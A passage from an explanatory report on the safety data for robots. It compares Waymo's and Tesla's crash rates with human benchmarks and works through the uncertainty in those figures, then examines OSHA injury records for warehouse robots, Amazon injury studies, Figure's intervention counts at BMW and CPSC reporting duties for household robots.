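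Publication can also help expose an omission like Cruise's. The city officials who watched the full video on October 3 could have seen that a published narrative left out the dragging. A witness to one of Tesla's crashes had no published narrative to compare with what they saw.

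## Waymo's mileage data and the comparison with human drivers

Calculating how often a company's cars crash requires knowing how many miles they drove. NHTSA does not collect that figure, but Waymo publishes its own. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company lists the miles for each city and the federal report number of every crash it counts, so anyone can match the crashes to the government's files and recalculate the rates.

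| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo uses it to calculate how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance. It estimates that they would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, compared with about 183 for Waymo.

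The serious-injury result is based on only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. If such crashes happen independently and at random, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, at the 95% confidence level. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 99%, before allowing for errors in the benchmark. The same calculation for injuries gives a narrower range of about 79% to 85%.

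Waymo's researchers have published papers on the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's injury crash rate was 96% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common for Waymo.

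### An outside check

In July 2026, researchers at IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, released their own comparison, which they have submitted to a journal. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used Waymo's mileage up to the end of 2024, about 50 million miles, but chose the crashes differently.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They read the narratives of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

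Waymo: 64 ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Counting every "maybe" as a yes biased the comparison against Waymo, so the real difference may be larger.

The results for single cities and crash types are much less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so one fewer would have halved Waymo's rate there. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's newer figures, which cover more than five times the distance, include nine injury crashes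 with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the benchmark rate.

IIHS is not entirely independent of Waymo, because Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo staff write a checklist for studies of this kind. Both comparisons also depend on mileage that Waymo reports itself. California's new mileage reports should let the state check future figures for Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, which account for 55% of the miles so far.

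### Counting the same crashes

Human drivers and robotaxi companies report very different crashes. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Few people would call the police about such a bump. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would make its cars look far worse than they are, so Waymo focuses its comparisons on crashes that caused injuries or set off air bags.

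Even injuries often go unreported. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so police files contain about 68 of every 100. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the missing ones. Undoing the correction shows how much it matters:

3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 injury crashes per million miles

Without the correction, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 74% below the human rate, instead of 82%. The national estimate used for the correction may not fit Phoenix or San Francisco, as Waymo concedes, but the main result holds without it. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with air bag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

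Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by removing Waymo's minor crashes instead of adding unreported human ones. Their method has a different weakness, which is that it relies on narratives the companies wrote. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model read the same kind of narratives and identify which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the reports' separate fields for the point of contact showed that the self-driving car struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how operators describe the crashes. Human readers may be less influenced by the wording, but they too have only the company's account.

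Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. This treats Waymo and human drivers equally, but it omits crashes that a robotaxi causes without touching anything. Since June 2025, the federal order has exempted some minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi, even if a passenger is slightly hurt, so Waymo's statement that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury is no longer quite true. Its injury count may therefore miss a few recent crashes, unless the company reports them anyway.

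### Comparing like with like on the road

The choice of streets affects the estimated human crash rate more than the correction for unreported crashes does. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS found a human rate of 1.27. Without the correction, Waymo's benchmark would be 4.56, still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland.

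Waymo's approach is fairer to a car that spends its day in busy city streets, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen. The IIHS rate can serve as a stricter test, after the same correction for unreported injuries:

1.27 ÷ 0.68 = 1.87 injury crashes per million miles

Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 64% below this figure and 90% below its own benchmark. Both comparisons favour Waymo, although the size of its advantage is much less certain than the narrow confidence intervals suggest, because they account for random variation but not for a poorly chosen benchmark.

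Empty cars also affect the injury figures. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so their crashes could injure only people outside them. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its air bags deploy even when the car is empty, and that air-bag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats explain only some of the reduction in injuries.

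Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. Waymo has no good way to exclude drunk drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Comparing a robotaxi with the average still shows what happens if it replaces a typical driver, but does not show that it matches a careful one. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

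### Why there are too few miles to judge deaths

Deaths are so rare that a company can drive a long way without one and still not be safer than human drivers. A short calculation shows how far is enough. If fatal crashes happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *N* miles is e^(−rN). The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would leave a 5% chance of a clean record:

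e^(−rN) = 0.05

rN = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3 ÷ N

A company with no events in *N* miles can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*N* per mile. The US death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show a rate below one per 100 million, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death. The research organisation RAND made this calculation famous in 2016, when it used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles, far more than any company had then driven.

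The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles.

3 ÷ 50 million = 6 per 100 million miles

Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At the human rate, Waymo would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over the distance it drove and would have had none about a third of the time. Its record of no fatal crashes was also compatible with a rate nearly three times the human one.

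Waymo has driven much further since, but the 3/*N* rule applies only if there has still been no fatal crash. With one fatal crash, the limit rises to about 4.7/*N*, whoever was at fault. On its page, Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately. The low number of serious injuries is encouraging, since many of those crashes could have killed someone, but it is indirect evidence about deaths.

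### Tesla's robotaxis

Outsiders had to estimate the mileage of Tesla's robotaxis. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, started from about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025 and used an estimate of 800,000 by mid-January. Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin.

800,000 ÷ 14 ≈ 57,000 miles per crash

Tesla's own safety report estimates that the average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which is the basis for the headline's "4x". Neither chance nor the imprecise mileage estimate easily explains the difference. The uncertainty interval for the robotaxis' 14 crashes runs from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000 miles, and they would have had to drive 3.2 million miles with that many crashes to match Tesla's figure for human drivers.

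A bigger problem is that the two crash counts may use different definitions. The 14 crashes include contacts at 1 and 2 mph, and one in which a bus and a stationary Tesla collided. It isn't clear that Tesla's figure for human drivers includes bumps this slight. The robotaxis may well have crashed more often than people would have, but the data don't show precisely how many times more often.

Gioino also reports that the robotaxis crashed at eight times the human rate, based on a national average of one crash every 500,000 miles. That average also understates how often human drivers crash, because it counts a crash between two cars only once. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its total should be compared with the number of crashed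 vehicles. By that measure, average drivers would have had about 2.6 crashes in 800,000 miles instead of 1.6, and Tesla's 14 would be about five times as many. The comparison is still unfair to Tesla, because few people report a 1 mph bump to the police.

### Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving

Tesla has also made safety claims about Full Self-Driving, its level 2 system. Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using the system "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Elon Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". In a June 2026 letter based largely on a Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine such claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

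Their best objection is that Tesla compared crashes in which its own cars' air bags deployed with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many towed cars have had no air-bag deployment, so the human figure covers a wider range of crashes. Tesla could have used federal data on air-bag crashes instead.

The senators also object that Tesla compares its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older. This criticism is fair in principle and also applies to Waymo's benchmark. The Swiss Re results suggest that vehicle age may have a small effect, but they are based on Waymo's cars and insurance claims, so Tesla would need to run its own comparison with newer vehicles.

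Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. As the senators note, a driver may switch the system off because it has done something dangerous, but a five-second limit would still catch many of these cases, including a shutdown like Pony.ai's. Nobody outside Tesla can tell how much the choice of limit matters without knowing how many crashes fall between the two.

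Missing data are a more serious problem. Tesla relies on its cars to send crash data automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends them. Tesla's count may therefore miss some of the worst crashes, while police records of human crashes do not depend on this equipment.

Even if Tesla corrected all of this, its figures would still measure the software together with a driver who must watch the road. If the driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the software looks safer than it is. Waymo's cars had no driver to do this, so its results are a much better measure of what the software can do, although remote staff sometimes advised it.

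### The limits of voluntary mileage

Mandatory crash reports and Waymo's mileage data are strong evidence that its cars have crashed less often than average human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. Two research groups reached this result by different methods, and Waymo would risk federal penalties if it left out a serious crash. There is no comparable evidence for other robotaxi companies. IIHS identified 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a person might have reported to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published the necessary mileage. Companies with poor records have little reason to publish their mileage, so the published rates may come mainly from safer companies.

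Estimates of the whole industry's mileage are a weak substitute for actual mileage data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) divides Waymo's total of about 170 million miles by December 2025 by the company's estimated share of the market. Two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%, give industry totals of 347 million and 250 million miles. The paper averages the two shares and finds that incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Part of that fall may have occurred because the federal order stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025.

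Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This shows that driverless cars crash differently, but not whether they crash less often. The method also has to account for how companies handle towing. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, because fleet operators collect cars that can't resume driving even when the damage is slight.

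IIHS wants companies to report their miles every month, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising. Its president, David Harkey, said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

Monthly figures would also help with Waymo, whose headline rates combine every software version since its driverless service began. Suppose a faulty update doubled its injury crash rate for a month in which its cars drove 17 million miles. The cars would have about 23 injury crashes that month instead of 11, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles.

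## Warehouse robots and workplace injury records

The United States does not appear to have a rule for warehouse robot accidents like NHTSA's order for car crashes. Instead, employers must report worker injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, whatever the cause. OSHA's records therefore include people hurt by robots, but those cases are hard to find.

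### What employers must report

The worker's injury determines what the employer has to do. The deadlines below come from the current text of the regulation, eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*. The logging criteria come from OSHA's *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements; Withdrawal* (2025).

| What happens to the worker | What the employer must do |
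|---|---|
| Dies within 30 days of the incident | Report to OSHA within 8 hours |
| Enters hospital for treatment, or loses an eye or a body part such as a fingertip, within 24 hours of the incident | Report to OSHA within 24 hours |
| Misses work, moves to lighter duties, loses consciousness or needs more than first aid | Record the injury in a log |
| Needs only first aid and carries on working | Nothing |

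The deadline starts when the employer knows about the injury and knows that it was work-related. A hospital stay only for observation or tests does not count. Before a 2014 revision, employers had to report hospital stays only when three or more workers were involved, according to OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*.

An urgent report must identify the establishment and give the place, time and type of event, the number of workers hurt, their names, a contact person and a brief description. The employer does not have to give the robot's model or software version, or say who was controlling it.

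Suppose a humanoid robot drops a heavy box on a warehouse worker and breaks her foot. If a hospital admits her for surgery that day, her employer must tell OSHA, but it could describe the accident as a box falling on an employee's foot, without mentioning the robot. If the emergency room puts the foot in a cast and sends her home, the employer only has to log the injury. If the box misses her, OSHA's rules require no record. The rules also require nothing of the robot's maker, which may never hear of the accident, and they don't cover a customer standing nearby.

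Most employers with more than 10 workers must keep the log, along with a more detailed report on each case and a yearly summary. Many send OSHA the summary electronically. OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2023) requires workplaces with 100 or more employees in designated industries to send the log and case reports too, as OSHA (2022) had proposed. The summary includes the hours employees worked, which allows OSHA to calculate injury rates, but no one has to report how long the robots ran.

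The Labor Department's inspector general found that an average of 59% of establishments failed to submit their required yearly reports between 2016 and 2020, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). OSHA could not tell whether a particular establishment had to file, so it could not remind those that hadn't filed or cite them effectively.

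### Searching the records for robots

Researchers have to find robot accidents by reading employers' written descriptions. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in OSHA's severe-injury reports, about ten a year. They sorted the descriptions by what the worker was doing, what set off the accident and what contributed to it.

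Stationary robots were involved in 54 of the accidents, which led to 66 injuries, most of them severed fingers or broken bones in the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, most often broken legs and feet. A general-purpose robot with both arms and wheels could plausibly cause either kind of injury. The researchers called for collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, and for more structured and detailed accident narratives.

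The true number of severe accidents is probably higher than 77. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* explains that OSHA's public data cover only 32 of 54 states and territories because the rest run their own workplace-safety programmes. An employer might also write that a cart struck a worker without mentioning that the cart was driving itself.

Workers' compensation claims reveal many more accidents because they include milder injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state insurer's claims for terms such as "robot", "AGV" (automated guided vehicle) and the misspelling "robto". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 claims found and kept 1,076, or about 54 a year in a single state. In 85% of those, the worker missed seven or fewer days of work.

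Only 64 of the Ohio claims involved mobile robots, and only four came from transportation, warehousing and utilities combined. These low counts do not show that warehouse robots are safe, because most very large employers insure themselves and the data may leave out the warehouses with the most robots.

The claim narratives were one to three sentences long and often omitted basic facts. In 55% of cases, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether its power was on. Claims fell by 51% over the two decades, but the researchers had no reliable employee counts, so they could not calculate claim rates. They suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number.

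Deaths are easier to count than injuries. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41, also using a keyword search. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. That is more than three times as many a year as Sanders and colleagues found in the United States, which has a far larger workforce. Korean factories may be more dangerous, but much of the difference could come from what each country counts.

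### Injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses

Robots also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous work, and a search for robot accidents misses this benefit. A study of US workplaces from 2005 to 2011 linked 1.34 additional industrial robots per 1,000 workers to about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers, according to EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries*.

The evidence from warehouses is more mixed. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, used yearly injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. They linked robots to a 40% decrease in severe injuries, defined as those that made an employee miss work, and a 77% increase in injuries without missed work. The robots in these warehouses do much of the heavy lifting and spare workers long walks, but the remaining jobs are faster and more repetitive.

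Whether total injuries go up depends on the mix at the start. Suppose a warehouse without robots has four severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers each year. Applying the study's percentages gives:

Severe: 4 × 0.60 = 2.4

Non-severe: 4 × 1.77 = 7.1

The total rises from 8 to about 9.5, even though severe injuries fall. The total would have fallen if the warehouse had started with fewer than about 0.52 non-severe injuries for each severe one (0.40 ÷ 0.77).

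Earlier investigations appear to have reached the opposite conclusion about severe injuries. The news organisation Reveal found that the rate of serious injuries was 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses from 2016 to 2019, as Engadget reported. A union coalition, the Strategic Organizing Center (SOC), calculated a rate of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% higher than at the other sites, according to OnLabor.

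Part of the disagreement comes from the word "serious". SOC (2024) includes any injury that takes workers away from their usual job, even if they come in and do something lighter. Burtch and colleagues would count that injury as non-severe. The two results could fully agree if about 80% of the injuries that SOC counted at non-robotic sites were of this lighter kind:

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 1.77 = 1.54

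If the share was lower, something else must explain the rest, such as differences in the size or workload of the sites.

Amazon says its own 2022 data show lower rates at robotic sites, both for injuries with missed work and for all recordable injuries. The second claim conflicts with the union figures, but it covers a later year, and conditions may have changed. A simple comparison of sites can mislead in either direction if the warehouses where Amazon put robots already differed from the others.

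### The Senate report and Amazon's reply

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (December 2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), investigated Amazon's warehouses as a whole. It drew on 135 interviews with workers, 285 documents from Amazon and the company's injury records. The report found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other companies' warehouses.

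These two comparisons differ so much because Amazon makes up a large part of the industry average. The Nation (2024) gives the example of warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, the group Amazon compares itself with, where Amazon employs 79% of the workers. Amazon's injury rate was 71% above the other companies' rate of 3.8 per 100 employees, or about 6.5.

Group average: 0.79 × 6.5 + 0.21 × 3.8 ≈ 5.9

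Amazon's injury rate is only about 10% above this average because its own injuries have raised the average. Amazon objects that competitors report their injuries under different industry codes, which would make the figure for other companies less reliable.

The committee also described two internal Amazon studies. Project Soteria, begun in 2020, examined a period in the pandemic when Amazon gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed speed targets. It found that both policies reduced the risk of injury, but managers refused to make them permanent, partly because of concerns about productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Project Elderwand estimated that workers who pick products from shelves face a higher risk of lower-back injury above 1,940 repetitive movements per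 10-hour shift. Amazon never enforced this as a limit, The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* reports.

Amazon replied that its economists had found Soteria's analysis flawed, and that a trial of forced breaks under Elderwand had not worked. Amazon's best evidence is a court case in Washington State. After six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the state's citations against the company and ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling counts against the committee's central claim, although the state's failure to prove a hazard does not show that the pace is safe.

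Amazon also pointed to its falling injury rates. Between 2019 and 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries with missed work fell by 75%. If injuries with missed work made up more than about 37% of recordable injuries in 2019, the rate of all other recordable injuries must have risen. Employers can also reduce missed work by giving injured people lighter tasks, so the 75% drop does not necessarily mean that injuries became that much less serious.

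The committee suspected that some injuries were never logged. Injuries treated only with first aid do not have to be logged, so a warehouse clinic that keeps giving a worker first aid instead of sending her to a doctor can keep her injury out of the records. Amazon denies doing this and says an OSHA investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors.

### Injuries from the pace of work

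A robot's work can cause an injury without the robot touching anyone. Suppose mobile robots bring shelves to a worker who used to walk between them, so she can now pick items much faster. Some workers at robotic warehouses described targets two to three times as high as at other sites in online posts that Burtch and colleagues analysed, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). After several months of faster picking, her shoulder hurts, and a doctor tells her to do lighter work.

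If a warehouse worker strains her shoulder while working with a robot, her employer logs the injury but doesn't have to send OSHA an urgent report, because she wasn't hospitalized. The employer doesn't have to mention the robot in the log entry, and the forms have no field for how fast she was working or what set her pace. A search for robot accidents would find her case only if somebody happened to write a word like "robot" in the description. About a fifth of the Ohio claims did involve overexertion, such as strains from loading parts for a robot, but those claims include only cases in which somebody mentioned the machine.

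Researchers can see the effect of pace only by comparing whole warehouses, and they have to find out for themselves which ones use robots. Burtch and colleagues found that sprains and strains rose more at robotic sites than at others during busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale, relative to injuries such as cuts and fractures. This supports pace as a cause, because the robots are there all year but the workload peaks in those periods. The comparison can't show whether a particular worker would have been injured without the robots.

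In July 2025, OSHA withdrew a 2010 proposal to give musculoskeletal disorders, which include many sprains and strains, their own column in the log. The agency argued that a total would combine conditions with many different causes, and that national statistics already described the cases with missed work. The second argument is weak for robotic warehouses, where the increase was in injuries without missed work, because the government collects details on those only for a rotating selection of industries. The first argument is sound, since a tick in the column would not have shown whether robots were involved.

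OSHA's forms don't collect information about work pace, though it often exists. The Senate committee found that Amazon closely tracks each worker's speed, and Amazon says employees can look up their own figures at any time. An investigator could compare those figures with the injury log.

### How Figure counted interventions at BMW

Injury records also leave out how often people have to step in to keep a robot working. Figure AI tracked this during an 11-month trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two Figure 02 humanoids placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding, according to Assembly Magazine (2025).

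Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* defines interventions as the "number of times a human must pause or reset the robot", with a target of zero per shift. The robots also had to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and complete each cycle within 84 seconds. Figure reports that the robots ran for over 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, but it doesn't report how many interventions there were or whether the robots met the target.

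The definition is narrow. It leaves out a remote operator who gives the robot advice, and a colleague who straightens a part while the robot carries on. The accuracy target shows how much this could matter:

90,000 parts ÷ 3 per cycle = 30,000 cycles

30,000 × 1% = 300 cycles

The robots could have misloaded parts nearly 300 times and still met the target. Somebody may have had to correct each mistake, but the correction would count as an intervention only if that person had to pause or reset the robot. The word "must" also leaves room for judgment, for example when a worker pauses the robot because a colleague has walked too close. California's old disengagement rule left similar room.

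Even 1,250 hours without an intervention would have shown only that the true rate was below 3 ÷ 1,250 per hour, or one intervention every 417 hours, by the same 3/*N* rule that applies to Waymo's fatal crashes. That is about one every 42 ten-hour shifts, which falls short of showing that a robot can work unattended for months.

Without the number of interventions, outsiders can't calculate an intervention rate, just as they can't tell how much evidence supports the 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz. BMW now plans to use the newer Figure 03 to put parts in order for the assembly line, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*. This sequencing work is closer to warehouse work than loading a welding fixture is, and the intervention count from the first trial would have been a useful baseline.

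## Household robots and consumer-product reports

US companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about products that may be dangerous. If a household robot hurts a child, the injury counts as evidence of danger, but no company has to report it simply because it happened. By contrast, when a robot puts a warehouse worker in hospital, the employer must report the injury whatever caused it. CPSC also learns of accidents from a sample of hospitals and from complaints by the public.

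### The 24-hour duty

The duty applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2023), they must report "immediately" once they have information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product:

- breaks a mandatory safety rule, or a voluntary standard that CPSC has relied on
- has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public
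- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

CPSC has no mandatory standard for home robots that use AI, so a report about a robot's behaviour would normally rest on one of the last two grounds. The agency interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026). A company that isn't sure whether it has to report can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 business days. It can report without having found the cause, and its report can deny that the product is defective.

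The company first decides for itself whether it must report. Arnold & Porter's *Consumer Product Safety Notification Requirements* (2008), a law firm's guide, notes that neither the statute nor CPSC's regulations set an objective standard for the last two grounds. The number of products sold, the severity of the risk and any pattern in the failures all matter, but no fixed number of injuries makes a report mandatory. NHTSA's order leaves much less to the company's judgment, since a deployed air bag or a trip to hospital makes a crash reportable.

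Engineers explained the kick in Xinjiang by saying that the robot was functioning as intended, but a robot maker could not rely on that explanation. In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC Gets Aggressive about Failure to Report* quotes CPSC's recall handbook, which warns that a product can be defective even when the company designed, made and marketed it exactly as planned.

A company also cannot escape the duty by leaving complaints unread. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) treats it as knowing whatever it would have learned by using "due care to ascertain the truth of complaints". This goes further than NHTSA's definition of notice, which does not require a carmaker to investigate. It is less clear whether a robot maker must also search its machines' data for accidents that nobody has complained about. European law is more explicit on this point. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer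 robotics* (2026) explains that manufacturers of consumer robots there must monitor safety continuously.

A company that knowingly fails to report faces a civil penalty, and "knowingly" includes what a reasonable person would have known. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the limits at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series. New limits, adjusted for inflation, were due by December 1, 2026, but CPSC does not appear to have published them yet. Each product involved counts as a separate offence under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties*, so a company reaches the maximum quickly:

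$17,150,000 ÷ $120,000 ≈ 143 products

A company that hides a defect in 143 robots therefore risks the same maximum civil penalty as one that hides it in 100,000. That penalty would ruin a start-up that had sold 1,000 robots at $20,000 each, because it would take most of the company's $20 million in revenue. It would matter much less to a large manufacturer.

### A treadmill that changed speed by itself

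No humanoid or other general-purpose home robot appears to have had a CPSC recall by early December 2026. Treadmills are a useful substitute because they are powerful machines that people use at home, often with children nearby.

The Horizon T101-05 treadmill could speed up, slow down or stop without any input from the user. Its seller, Johnson Health Tech Trading, received at least 874 reports of such events between March 2018 and October 2022, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). The Office of Senator Welch (2026) says more than 70 people were injured. The company recalled about 192,000 treadmills on October 27, 2022. In August 2026, it agreed to pay the penalty to settle CPSC's charge that it had failed to report immediately.

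$16,875,000 ÷ 192,000 ≈ $88 per treadmill

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) argues that penalties of this size are "simply the cost of doing business". Johnson's record gives the argument some support, because CPSC's acting chairman notes that the company had already paid two penalties for similar failures (Feldman, 2026, *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*). This time the settlement also requires a permanent product-safety officer, yearly internal audits and three years of sworn compliance reports.

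The consequences sometimes go beyond a civil penalty. Royal Sovereign, which sold portable air conditioners, paid or owed more than $24 million in penalties, fines and restitution and closed permanently after pleading guilty to a criminal charge, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026).

A robot that occasionally loses its grip would produce complaints much like those about the Horizon treadmill. Each one could look like the customer's mistake, and the fault might not recur when a technician tested the robot. The company would see the pattern long before any single customer could.

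### What CPSC can publish

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limits what CPSC can publish about a named product. Before the agency releases information that would let the public identify a manufacturer, it normally has to take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair, and give the company 15 days to comment.

Reports that companies file under the 24-hour duty have stronger protection from disclosure. CPSC generally cannot release them unless it has begun a formal case against the product, accepted a remedy such as a recall, obtained the company's consent or found that public safety requires faster disclosure. It can also release reports on products that appear to break a safety rule, but this exception is unlikely to help with robots while no such rule exists for them.

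The protection has a reasonable purpose, since an early report can be wrong and a company may be more willing to report a doubtful case if its competitors won't read about it. But it would also prevent a family choosing a home robot from finding out that the maker had reported several injuries. NHTSA's crash reports, by contrast, are public except for information that companies claim is confidential.

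CPSC can still issue a warning when a company refuses to recall a product. In April 2021 it told families with small children or pets to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, which could pull a child underneath. Peloton disputed the warning, then recalled the treadmill the next month. The company later agreed to a penalty of just over $19 million, partly for failing to report the hazard immediately, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023).

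### The agency in 2026

President Trump fired CPSC's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025. An appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, and a judge closed the commissioners' case on November 30, as Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reports. The commission regained a quorum on September 8, when the second of two new members took office, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

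Consumer Reports' *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026) draws on an investigation that found the commission (CPSC) had become smaller and slower, and that important safety rules had stalled or been withdrawn. Yet enforcement increased, with annual recalls rising by nearly 93% from 2021 to 2025 and warnings issued without a company's agreement rising by over 700%, according to LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026). The CPSC has also said it will review every recall for late reporting.

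This makes a new mandatory standard for home robots seem unlikely soon. A maker that receives hundreds of complaints and doesn't report them still has good reason to fear the agency, but that deterrent depends on people complaining.

### One dropped pan

Suppose a household robot is clearing a kitchen counter when a pan slips from its hand and hits a four-year-old on the head. A hospital closes the cut with three stitches and sends the child home. CPSC could learn about this in three ways.

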